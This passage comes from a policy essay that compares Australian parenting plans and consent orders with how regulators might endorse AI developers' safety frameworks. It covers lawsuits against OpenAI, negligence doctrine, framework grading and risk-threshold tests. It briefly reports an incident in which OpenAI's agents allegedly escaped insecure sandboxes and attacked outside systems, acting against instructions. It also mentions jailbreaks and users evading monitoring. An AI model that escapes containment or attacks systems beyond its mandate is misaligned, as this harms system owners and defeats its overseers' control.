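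OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. A longer version of the statement, quoted by Smalley, adds that OpenAI had notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

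The point about other labs may help OpenAI against the claim of unfairness, because it suggests the whole industry finds these models hard to contain. It helps less against the claim of deception, because if OpenAI said its sandboxes were secure and they were not, similar failures at other labs would not make that statement true. The rest of the reply is about what the company did after July, but the deception claim is mainly about what it said before then.

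### Florida and the other states

Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the state wants to hold personally liable. It opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so."

Most of the statements that Florida challenges in its lawsuit are advertisements. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, OpenAI told parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". It also promoted ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm and managing one's health. Altman called a new model a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state counters with a study by the BBC and other broadcasters in which AI chatbots,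 including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. It also complains that the advertisements did not warn users that ChatGPT can be wrong.

Florida sues only under its own law and expressly disclaims any federal claim. It relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and asks the court to abate a public nuisance. Both states' cases involve deception and nuisance, but the victims differ. Florida's are people who used ChatGPT or were hurt by its users, while California's are the public at large and the owners of systems that OpenAI's agents attacked. A safety framework is mainly about the second group, so California's case is the better guide to how much a framework counts in court.

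Florida's complaint does cite a published policy, OpenAI's "Model Specifications", which set out how the company's models should behave. To show that the court has authority over the nonprofit foundation, the state points out that the foundation publishes these rules. It makes a similar argument about Altman, who it says personally directed safety policy. The rules contain no promise to Florida, and Altman made none, but a company that publishes rules for its products and names the person responsible for them makes potential defendants easier to identify.

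Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, with an emphasis on children. The states call several things a façade, including an unfulfilled pledge to put a larger share of OpenAI's computing power into safety research. This is probably OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

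Of the statements in these lawsuits, that pledge is the most like a clause in a safety framework because it was voluntary, concerned the future and included a number. Under the Australian test, the dispute would be over what grounds OpenAI had for the pledge in July 2023. The pledge might pass if managers had set the computing power aside and later took it back, but it might fail if nobody had worked out where the computing power would come from. OpenAI could also argue that the four years run until July 2027.

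### When a broken promise is evidence of carelessness

Someone injured by a developer can also sue in negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused their injury. The company's own policy can help prove that it failed to take reasonable care. If OpenAI's rules required a test before release and its staff skipped it, the injured person's lawyer could argue that the company itself had considered the test necessary.

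But a company's policy doesn't set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in the garden section of an Indiana shop. The trial judge told the jury that they could treat Wal-Mart's employee rules as evidence of what the company recognised as ordinary care. Although the jury could still hear about the rules, Indiana's Supreme Court set the verdict aside because the test is what a reasonable business would do, and Wal-Mart might have asked more of its staff than that. The court also worried that companies would be punished for setting themselves high standards.

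For the same reason, a company cannot use its policy as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held a tugboat company liable for losing two barges in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that followed its framework exactly could also lose if the framework was too weak.

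A promise can sometimes also help to create the duty. American courts recognise a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no obligation to start. The injured person generally has to show that they relied on the protection, or that doing the job badly put them in more danger. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains an assurance that someone might try to use to support such a claim. The complaint concerns a man whose mental state allegedly deteriorated while he used GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

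Altman gave the assurance in response to safety researchers who had warned that safety was losing out to "shiny products". He said there was a lot more to do and that "we are committed to doing it". This is too vague to hold anyone to, because it is hard to say what OpenAI committed to do. The same complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o sooner. If true, that is much stronger evidence, and it would be stronger still if a published framework had specified how long testing should take.

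### Whether companies would learn to say less

If a company can be sued over what it says about safety, its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. Unlike the fear that companies would write weaker terms for a regulator, this worry applies to promises that nobody has endorsed, and so to every company that publishes a framework now.

The argument has some merit. Deception law is hardest on specific statements because a court can find them false. American courts generally excuse vague boasts as puffery that no reasonable person relies on. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which Florida quotes, may count as puffery, but a promise to run a named test before every release wouldn't. A cautious lawyer would therefore cut the promise and keep the boast, and readers would know less about what the company does.

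Still, companies have strong reasons to keep making safety claims. Parents and businesses want to hear that a product is safe before they pay for it, and Florida's complaint includes many advertisements that a company could not have run if it had stayed silent. Silence also doesn't protect a company from claims of nuisance or unfairness. The duty to have reasonable grounds is also less demanding for an honest company than the objection suggests. A developer can promise outside testing quite safely if it has booked the testers and kept the paperwork. Where it is unsure, it can say "we intend to", which would make its framework less impressive but more accurate.

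When American websites could choose whether to post a privacy policy, a site that posted none ran less risk of a deception claim than one that made promises. A California law ended that choice for most commercial sites in 2004 by requiring any that collected Californians' personal information to post a policy and comply with it. Many companies responded with long policies that reserved the right to do almost anything. Requiring an AI company to publish a safety framework would stop it from staying silent, but someone would also have to specify what the framework must contain.

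Parents face a milder version of the same problem. John might refuse to put a generous offer in writing in case a judge later uses it against him. He has less to fear than a developer, though, because under section 65DAB the judge uses the plan to work out what would be good for the children now, not to punish him for having made the offer.

### Using a company's promise to decide what happens next

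The two fields differ most in how they use a promise that no one has endorsed. A family judge uses a parenting plan to help decide future care arrangements. In the lawsuits against OpenAI, the states use the company's statements mainly to show that it has already done something wrong. This gives a company good reason to expect that anything it publishes could be used against it in court, and gives the public little help in working out how the company should behave from now on.

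A legislature could give developers' safety frameworks the legal use they lack by copying section 65DAB. When setting safety terms for a developer, a regulator would have to consider the developer's most recent framework if doing so would protect the public. The regulator would start from procedures the company's engineers already knew, and could depart from them without proving that the company had lied. A company that had written a careful framework would have some chance of keeping it.

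The wording would need one change, which is to extend the duty to earlier versions of a developer's framework. The latest parenting plan deserves attention because both parents signed it, but a developer that saw regulation coming could, on its own, publish a weaker framework the week before and ask the regulator to start from there. The duty should especially cover promises the company kept for a year or two and then dropped, since it would be hard to argue that they were impractical.

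California's case could produce something similar without new legislation. OpenAI says it is setting up more isolated testing environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, Xinhua reported. These measures are currently voluntary. If the state wins or the two sides settle, a judge will need specific terms for the injunction, which is so far rather vague, and OpenAI's list of repairs would be an obvious source.

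## What an Australian court checks before it makes consent orders

If Karen and John still agree and want their timetable to bind them both, they can get consent orders without a hearing. They have to satisfy a court official, usually in writing, that the orders would be good for the children.

### From the form to the sealed orders

Parents file at least two documents, according to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *How do I apply for consent orders?*. One is an application form with the information the court needs to decide whether to make the orders. Another contains the orders, each in its own numbered paragraph, and both parents sign and date every page. If Karen and John agreed in their parenting plan to share the school holidays fairly, they have to specify in the orders who has the children from which day. The court won't advise them on what to ask for, because it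 may later have to decide a dispute between them.

They must also file a notice of child abuse, family violence or risk, even if they agree on everything, as the Queensland Law Handbook points out. They must tell the court about any family violence order that relates to the child or a member of the child's family. The application form has its own question about risk, which the court revised extensively in 2022 after consulting its family violence committee, according to the NSW Bar Association's *FCFCOA Consent orders forms updated*. Parents who settle during a contested case must explain in a separate annexure how the proposed orders deal with any allegation of abuse or violence.

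The filing fee has been $205 since July 2025, according to the comparison site Compare Divorce Lawyers (2026), though court fees usually rise each July. People who hold certain concession cards or can show financial hardship can apply for an exemption.

A registrar then reads the file. Registrars are court lawyers who exercise some of the judges' powers, and they decide most of these applications without meeting the parents. The registrar can make the orders, dismiss the application, or email the parents for amended documents or more information, such as an affidavit (a sworn statement) explaining why the orders are in the children's best interests. Parents usually have four weeks to respond, according to *Consent Orders*, a blog post by the law firm RM Family Law, and if they miss the deadline the court dismisses the application without further notice. Lawyers commonly report a wait of six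 to eight weeks for the registrar's review, but the court doesn't guarantee a timeframe. If the registrar makes the orders, Karen and John download a copy with the court's seal on it.

Under the court's guide, people can't use this route for special medical procedures, most orders about children born through surrogacy, or orders in favour of someone who is not a parent, grandparent or other relative. In these cases, two adults' agreement is a weaker sign that the child will be all right. A regulator of AI frameworks could also exclude some terms from its quick procedure, such as a clause that lets a company release a model above its own capability threshold in an emergency.

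The court finalised 16,617 applications for consent orders in 2024–25, a clearance rate of 99%, according to QLS Proctor's *Huge jump in federal court filings* (2025). That is about 66 every working day, including applications from couples who were only dividing their property. The court received 101,092 family law applications of all types that year, according to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Annual report showcases innovations for safe, accessible and inclusive justice* (2025).

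The clearance rate compares the number of cases the court finished with the number it received. Dismissed applications count as finished, so the rate doesn't measure how many the court approved. A court that refused a third of its applications could still report a clearance rate of 99%.

### The best-interests test since May 2024

Section 60CA of the Family Law Act makes the child's best interests paramount. They come before the parents' convenience and fairness between the parents. A timetable that gave John half the nights might be fair to him but still fail if the children had to spend two hours a day in the car.

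Section 60CC sets out how the court determines a child's best interests. Until 6 May 2024 it had two primary considerations and 14 additional ones, and a separate section presumed that equal shared parental responsibility was best for the child. The family lawyer Campbell (2024) explains in *Family Law Parenting Arrangements* that many people thought this presumption gave each parent a right to equal time. It did not, but the mistake affected private bargaining as well as trials. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, told Parliament in 2023 that the old provisions had influenced arrangements that parents made out of court or by consent.

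Parliament repealed the presumption and shortened the list. The wording now in force appears beside the old in Women's Legal Service NSW's *Comparison Table of 'Best Interest Factors' in the Family Law Act* (2024). The court must consider:

- what arrangements would promote the safety of the child and of each person who cares for the child, including safety from family violence, abuse and neglect
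- any views the child has expressed
- the child's developmental, psychological, emotional and cultural needs
- the capacity of each person who has, or would have, parental responsibility to provide for those needs
- the benefit to the child of a relationship with the parents and other significant people, where it is safe
- anything else relevant to the particular child

In assessing safety, the court must consider any history of violence, abuse or neglect involving the child or a carer, and any past or current family violence order that covers the child or a member of the child's family. If the child is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, the court must also consider the child's right to enjoy their culture and how the proposed order is likely to affect that right.

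The old section required courts to give protection from harm more weight than the benefit of a meaningful relationship with both parents. The new one has no such ranking. Campbell notes that Parliament deliberately put safety at the top of the list, but a judge still has to decide how much each consideration matters for a given family.

In a contested case, the judge may hear from both parents and a court expert who has met the children. With consent orders, the registrar learns almost everything about these six matters from the parents. If the nine-year-old hates changing houses midweek, the registrar will find out only if Karen or John mentions it.

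### What changes when everyone consents

The court's duty to consider the list is "subject to subsection (4)", under which the court may consider any of the listed matters but does not have to if all the parties consent to the order. The Act had the same exception before 2024, and Parliament kept it when it rewrote the list.

The exception only excuses the registrar from working through the checklist. Section 60CA has no exception for consent, so the registrar must still treat the children's best interests as paramount. Section 60CG also applies to agreed orders, and requires the court to avoid exposing anyone to an unacceptable risk of family violence, so far as it can while keeping the child's interests paramount. The registrar can treat the agreement as fairly good evidence that a timetable suits the family, but must still refuse orders that look bad for the children.

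*Harris v Caladine* (1991), a High Court property case, raised the question of how far a court can rely on an agreement. A deputy registrar had made consent orders dividing a former couple's property, and one of the former partners challenged them. The High Court had to decide whether an official who was not a judge could use the court's power. It held that judges could delegate some of their powers on two main conditions, which the Sydney firm Legal Helpdesk Lawyers summarises. Judges must continue to bear the major responsibility for exercising judicial power, and a judge must be able to review the registrar's decisions or hear an appeal from them.

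The Act allowed the court to make a property order only if the order was just and equitable. Members of the High Court considered that a couple's consent did not remove that requirement, but they accepted that an agreement could go a long way towards satisfying it, especially when both people had good legal advice and were bargaining at arm's length. This reasoning is less convincing when the orders are about children, who can't refuse a bad deal. Two people dividing the value of a house are each looking after their own interests, and either can refuse.

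Freedom Family Law's *Power to alter orders without a significant change of circumstance?* quotes a later judge who said something similar about parenting. The judge wrote that the duty to make orders in the child's best interests cannot "be fettered by any agreement between the parents", but added that there were good reasons not to intervene readily in many cases, perhaps the vast majority.

*Isles v Nelissen* (2022) shows what it can take for a court to reject orders that both parents have agreed to. According to the case summary in AIJA's *Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (Division 1) Appellate Division*, a boy of nearly seven alleged that his father had sexually assaulted him, and his mother tried to stop the father from seeing any of their four children. She later agreed to consent orders that would have let him see them unsupervised, but a government department that was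 also a party to the case opposed the orders. The trial judge found that the father posed an unacceptable risk, and the father lost his appeal.

The exception in section 60CC applies only if all the parties consent, so the judge had to consider the whole list because the department was opposed. The department could also bring evidence that neither parent wanted to use. If the same parents had filed the same terms on paper, with no department involved, a registrar would have had to spot the danger from the forms.

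A regulator that delegated its approvals to staff would face some of the issues in *Harris v Caladine*, though the constitutional rule about judicial power would not apply to it. Someone senior should be able to review a decision to approve a framework, and the official who approves it should be free of pressure from the rest of the government. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Federal Court Registrars* explains that in the Federal Court of Australia, a separate court, nobody can direct a registrar on how to exercise their powers. An official approving a framework should have at least that much protection when a minister is trying to attract the developer's next data centre.

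The authority to delegate must also be valid. In October 1997 Parliament passed the *Family Court of Western Australia (Orders of Registrars) Act 1997* to deal with "certain ineffective orders" that registrars there had made. A developer facing a large fine would check whether the official who approved its framework had the power to do so.

### Whether the check is a rubber stamp

Critics can make a fairly strong case that it is. The registrar has never met the family and reads documents that both parents want approved, and the law lets the registrar skip the list of factors. Nobody speaks for the children, whereas in a contested case the court can appoint a lawyer to represent their interests. The country's registrars have 66 applications to finish on an average working day, so they can't investigate many of them.

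The court's rules require notice to some other people who never signed the agreement. Suppose Karen and John also want to split John's superannuation, his retirement savings, with an order that binds the fund's trustee. They must send the trustee the proposed terms at least 28 days before they file, and the trustee can object. The court cannot make the order without proof that the trustee doesn't object. The children get no such notice, and it would be hard to design one for a seven-year-old. But a regulator could notify the public by publishing a developer's proposed terms for 28 days, and let hospitals, rival companies and researchers object before it approved them.

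The best reply to the critics is that parents know their own children. Karen and John know which child can't sleep before a change of house and which parent can get to the school by three. A registrar working from forms is unlikely to improve on the Thursday-to-Monday schedule they agreed on. A full inquiry would also take the parents' time and money, and some would settle for an unenforceable plan to avoid it. A light check seems about right for most families.

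It is harder to defend for families where one parent is afraid of the other. The notice of risk can give the registrar a reason to look more closely, but only if the frightened parent discloses the violence. Under the instructions on the 2020 version of the Family Court of Australia's *Notice of child abuse, family violence or risk*, the person filling it in must serve it on all the other parties. If Karen were afraid of John, she would have to give him a copy of what she had told the court about him.

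Queensland family law practitioners described this kind of pressure to a parliamentary inquiry in 2005. *Resolution outside the legal system*, by the House Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs, records their account that one spouse typically put a prepared draft in front of the other and demanded a signature. They were talking about written agreements that no court had checked, but a consent application signed under the same pressure would also look normal to a registrar, with two signatures on every page and "no" beside the question about risk.

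The court has a better way to screen for risk in contested cases. Its Lighthouse program gives parents a confidential questionnaire, so one parent can report violence without the other reading the answers. Extending similar screening to consent applications would address much of the criticism, but it would slow down thousands of families who have nothing to report.

Some researchers have studied whether agreed orders take account of violence. In *Allegations of Family Violence and Child Abuse in Family Law Children's Proceedings* (2007), Lawrie Moloney and colleagues at the Australian Institute of Family Studies examined court files from before the 2006 reforms. More than half of the files contained allegations of violence or abuse, often with little supporting evidence. Unless the evidence was strong, the allegations seemed to make little difference to the orders, many of which the parents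 had agreed to.

This supports the critics only in part. The files came from parents who had started a court case, so we can learn less from them about couples like Karen and John who file together from the beginning. The law and the forms have also changed a good deal since. The study looked at the files and did not follow the children afterwards, so it can't show how many of the orders turned out to be unsafe. To find that out, researchers would have to compare a sample of recent consent orders with later reports to police and child protection agencies.

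Even a careful refusal has limited effect. If the registrar dismisses the application, Karen and John can still follow the same timetable as a parenting plan, unless a child protection agency steps in. The court has only declined to make it binding. Similarly, if a regulator refused to endorse a weak safety framework, the developer could keep using it voluntarily unless the law attached some consequence to the refusal.

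The argument that parents know best applies only partly to developers. OpenAI knows more about its models than any regulator does, just as Karen knows more about her children than the registrar. But most parents love their children and will live with the results of a bad timetable, whereas a company bears only part of the harm when its model helps someone attack a hospital. It makes sense to let the company write the first draft because of what it knows, but that knowledge is a poor reason to trust the draft.

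Relying on disclosure is also riskier. OpenAI had reportedly made public only some of the incidents it acknowledged to California's investigators, and a regulator that read only the application might never have heard of the rest. The regulator would need its own sources, such as outside testers or a way for the company's engineers to report problems without their managers finding out.

### Why Parliament stopped registering parenting plans

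Under the older method, which lasted from June 1996 until January 2004, a court registered the parents' own plan. Section 63E then allowed the court to register a plan if it considered this appropriate, having regard to the child's best interests. The court had to consider the information that came with the application but did not have to go through the full list of factors. This check was much like the one for consent orders, but the registered plan kept any loose wording the parents had used.

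Registration also made plans much less flexible, since parents could no longer change them between themselves. According to the Department of Social Services' *1.1.P.21 Parenting plan (registered)*, a registered plan could cover only the parents as carers, so it could not cover a grandmother who had the children every Wednesday.

The Family Law Council, which advised the government, thought that registering parenting plans defeated their purpose. An article in the journal *Family Matters*, *Parenting Plans - Should they be set in concrete?* (1997), presents the Council's argument. The Council had never envisaged plans as formal agreements that a court could register. They were particularly for couples who still cooperated and wanted to make their own flexible arrangements without going to court, but registration offered these couples a court procedure.

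In March 2000 the Family Law Council advised the government on parenting plans, including whether section 63E was still needed. It worked on the advice with the National Alternative Dispute Resolution Advisory Council, a body on settling disputes outside court. The government introduced a bill to end registration on 12 February 2003, and both houses had passed it by 5 December. The Parliament of Australia's summary describes the bill as removing "the requirement to register parenting plans", which is misleading because registration had always been optional.

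Parliament later proposed that judges should consider a parent's most recent plan, a rule that became section 65DAB. The Family Law Council called it a "half way house" to registration. According to the House committee, the Council thought the rule would give plans "some gravitas" and still leave parents free to change them. Australia had tried making plans binding, then settled on having judges consider them, with consent orders available to parents who wanted a binding arrangement.

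Registration may have been unpopular simply because parents who wanted enforceable terms could already get consent orders, so it offered them nothing extra. This doesn't mean registration always fails, since a regulator that registered safety frameworks might not have to compete with an alternative like consent orders.

The complaint about flexibility is more worrying for AI. A family's needs change over years, but a developer may want to revise its tests several times between one model and the next. If a regulator registered the whole framework unchanged, the company would have to seek approval for every revision, including trivial ones, or follow tests that its own engineers considered out of date. Either would give it a reason to keep its framework short and vague. (How binding terms should change is a subject of its own.)

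Registering the whole document would also make every sentence in it binding, including the explanations, predictions and statements of good intentions that a typical framework mixes with its firm commitments.

The Australian Constitution would also prevent a regulator from giving its own ruling on a breach the force of a court order. In *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995), the High Court struck down a scheme under which a commission's decision on a complaint took effect as a court order once a court registry registered it. The commission was not a court, and registration could not turn its decision into an exercise of judicial power. Registered parenting plans avoided this problem because a court decided whether to register them. A regulator could still approve a framework as a set of rules and ask a court to penalise a breach.

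These difficulties are a reason to use the method that survived in family law. A regulator could issue its own instrument for the commitments an outsider could check, such as which tests the company will run and who will see the results, and leave the rest voluntary.

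## What a regulator could test in place of a child's best interests

A registrar reading Karen and John's proposed orders knows that the child's interests come first. The Family Law Act ranks them above everyone else's and lets the court refuse terms that both parents want. The registrar may find it hard to tell what is good for a seven-year-old, but doesn't have to weigh that against the interests of other people, such as John's employer.

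A regulator reading a safety framework has no instruction comparable to the child's best interests. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's security staff could use it to repair their systems, and a criminal could use it to break into them. Patients, customers, shareholders and people in countries where the model isn't even on sale all have a stake in the release and would not agree about it. Experts disagree about how likely a serious attack is. Even if they agreed, nobody has settled how much extra risk of a disaster the benefits would justify.

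A legislature could easily give the regulator a court's power to refuse. It would find it harder to write down the grounds for refusing.

### Whether "best interests" is any clearer

Family courts arguably manage with a test that is nearly as vague. Mnookin (1975) argued in *Child-Custody Adjudication* that "best interests" is indeterminate, so a judge can apply it faithfully and still have no way to tell which answer is right.

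Mnookin treated the judge's decision as a problem of rational choice. To choose between Karen's home and John's, the judge would have to work out what might happen to the children in each, estimate how likely each outcome was, and decide how good or bad it would be for them. She could not use psychological theories to predict with any confidence how a particular child would fare years later. Even if she knew that the children would be happier with John and do better at school with Karen, she would have to decide which mattered more, and people disagreed about such values.

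He defended the argument again nearly forty years later in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014). Many American states had by then given judges lists of factors, as Australia has, but he agreed with the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett that the lists included everything that might matter and so gave little guidance. He worried that judges relied on gut feeling.

Both of his complaints apply to AI, because the regulator would have to predict rare events with little theory to go on, and then compare harms and benefits that people value differently.

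Still, vague tests are common in law, and courts manage to apply them. *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, Carl Schneider's article on an American version of the best-interests test, treats discretion as the law's usual solution when nobody can write a rule that guides judges accurately. *Defining 'Best Interest'* (Newman, 2003) says that the words "lack all content", but that courts had developed more specific criteria that made their decisions modestly predictable.

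Family courts have learned from a very large number of cases, and a regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so the regulator might make a dozen decisions a year, many about models quite unlike the last one. A mistake by the regulator could also affect more people than a family judge's mistake, which falls mainly on one family.

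Mnookin accepted that some cases are easy. If one home exposes a child to a serious risk of irreversible harm and the other doesn't, the judge can choose without a theory of child development. Whatever the true level of risk, a regulator could likewise refuse a framework that would allow a company to release its most capable model without testing.

Mnookin also distinguished custody disputes from child protection, which counts against copying the family test. When two fit parents disagree, a judge has to choose an arrangement because the children have to live somewhere. When the state removes a child from neglectful parents, it is enforcing a minimum standard, and Mnookin thought a vague test gave officials too much power to interfere. A regulator approving frameworks would mostly be enforcing a minimum standard too. Under a test as open as "the public interest", an official could block a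 model because a minister disliked the company, and the company would struggle to prove it.

### What graders found too vague to test

Any test would require terms specific enough for the regulator to assess. Two groups have graded the published frameworks, and both found the terms inadequate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

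All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state how likely such harm could be before it would refuse to go ahead. No company set a maximum failure rate for its safeguards, such as how often a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) could succeed. Most also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep their discretion over important steps such as pausing development.

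The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence the institute supplied. Anthropic's safety framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The other four companies had published no framework and received a D- or an F. The reviewers complained that the frameworks' thresholds were rarely quantitative, which left outsiders unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

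Anthropic's framework earned 34% from one group and a B- from the other, so the marks depend heavily on the scale. It is more useful that both groups agreed numbers were missing. Both relied mainly on what companies had published, so a careful company with a badly written framework would do poorly. That is a serious limitation for judging how safe the companies are, but it matters less for endorsement, because a regulator can bind a company only to what is in the document.

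*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right danger, but two honest inspectors could apply it differently. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes British government guidance that recommends thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".

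*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes listing things an observer could watch a model do, such as help a research team produce leading results more than twice as fast as a team without it. In custody disputes between parents, Mnookin would similarly have voted to replace "best interests" with a rule that divides the children's time roughly as the parents divided it before they separated, because a court can establish what happened in the past more easily than what would be best.

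### An invented clause

To compare the tests a regulator might use, suppose a company's framework contains this invented clause: "We will not release a model above our cyber threshold until the risk is acceptable." Everyone agrees that the company's new model is above the threshold.

The regulator defines the risk as the annual chance that the released model contributes to a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures from laws in California and New York. Two evaluators then study the model. One puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. They agree on what the model can do but disagree on how many criminals would get past the company's customer checks.

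### A numerical risk limit

The regulator could set a maximum probability for a defined harm over a defined period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

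Suppose the limit for the invented clause is also 1 in 10,000 a year. This is more lenient than the nuclear limit, because it applies to a disaster rather than a death. The company could release the model if the regulator used the lower estimate, which is a tenth of the limit, but not if it used the higher one, which is ten times the limit.

The regulator therefore needs a rule for disagreements before it can apply the limit. An ordinary average of the two estimates is about 1 in 2,000, which fails. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by a large factor. Here it is exactly 1 in 10,000, so the release would pass only if the law said "no more than" rather than "below". If the regulator instead weighted the estimates by how much it trusted each, it would have to be about 91% confident in the lower one for the weighted average to meet the limit. The simplest rule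 is to require the company to show that every credible estimate is under the limit. This rule would stop the release here, and it seems fair because the company holds most of the information.

Estimates could plausibly differ this much. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify cyber risk. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each successful attempt, then compared the results with and without AI. They anchored the calculation to an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs were their own illustrative judgements. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical estimate.

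Evaluators are better at measuring what a model can do. They can test it on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Anterola and colleagues report results from spring 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on one range in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Earlier models had never finished it. But two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. To turn that into a yearly chance of disaster, an evaluator would also have to know how many criminals will try, how good they are and how well their targets defend themselves. In 2026 an evaluator could measure a model's capabilities with some confidence, but could make only a rough guess at the yearly probability.

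### Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable

Engineers and safety regulators often require companies to reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 already applies this idea to workplaces. An employer must consider how likely and how serious a harm is, what it knows or ought to know about the danger, and what it could do about it. It considers cost only after that, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so it can't skip a precaution just because the precaution costs slightly more than it is worth.

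Suppose the company in the example could verify every customer's identity for $2 million a year, that this would cut the risk by 90%, and, for simplicity, that the disaster would cost $1 billion. On the lower estimate, the expected loss is $10,000 a year and the checks would prevent $9,000 of it. They would cost more than 200 times what they saved, so the company could release the model without them. On the higher estimate, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the checks would prevent $900,000 of it. They would cost a little over twice what they saved, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the company would have to introduce them before release.

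The evaluators' disagreement matters less for cheap precautions. A $500 repair that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth making on either estimate, and the regulator could require it immediately.

For this test, the regulator needs a list of possible safeguards with the cost and effect of each. Evaluators can measure effects by attacking the safeguards, for instance by trying a thousand jailbreaks or applying for accounts with false papers. They would also need the company's records on stolen accounts and on how often users evade its monitoring. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders need audit access to check this, and that no existing body can compel companies to grant it for a standard they share. In 2026, evaluators therefore had the methods but often lacked the access. The company is also the main source of information about costs, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate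 them.

A bigger problem is that the test sets no upper limit on risk. If the only way to reduce a terrible risk is ruinously expensive, a company could argue that it has done all that is reasonable and release the model anyway. British nuclear regulators avoid this by using both tests. They treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and require operators to reduce any risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that scheme, the company would have to look for affordable safeguards even if the regulator accepted the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

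The regulator would also have to decide whose losses to count. If the identity checks delayed the hospital's access by three months, the company's accounts would not show the hospital's loss.

### Conformity with the current state of the art

The regulator could compare the company with its competitors instead of estimating the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe a rule from European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule's French name means roughly "overall at least as good".

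The two estimates hardly matter under this rule. If every rival with a similar model verifies its customers' identities, this company must do so too before release. If no rival does, this company can release its model without doing so, even if the true risk is 1 in 1,000.

The evidence is the easiest of the four to collect. Evaluators in 2026 could compare published frameworks and test results, and could try the same attacks on each company's products. But the regulator would have to define "state of the art" carefully, because under Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company that matched the typical framework would score about 18%, and one that matched the best practice on every point would score 54%.

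Even the stricter version has a serious flaw, because risks add up. If five companies each released a model with an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 200 a year, or nearly 5% over a decade, even though no company would be worse than the others. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because every company compares itself with a baseline that is also rising.

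Some frameworks already make comparisons of this kind. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy stated that if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that all the developers had similar ways out of their commitments. A company understandably wants one, because its own restraint achieves less if a rival sells the same capability with no safeguards. But a regulator that wrote the comparison into binding terms would let the least careful company set the standard. In the case of the tugboats without radios, Judge Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions. The state of the art makes sense as a minimum that every company must reach, but not as a limit on what a regulator can require.

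### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. The company writes it, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. The method spread in the offshore oil industry after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people.

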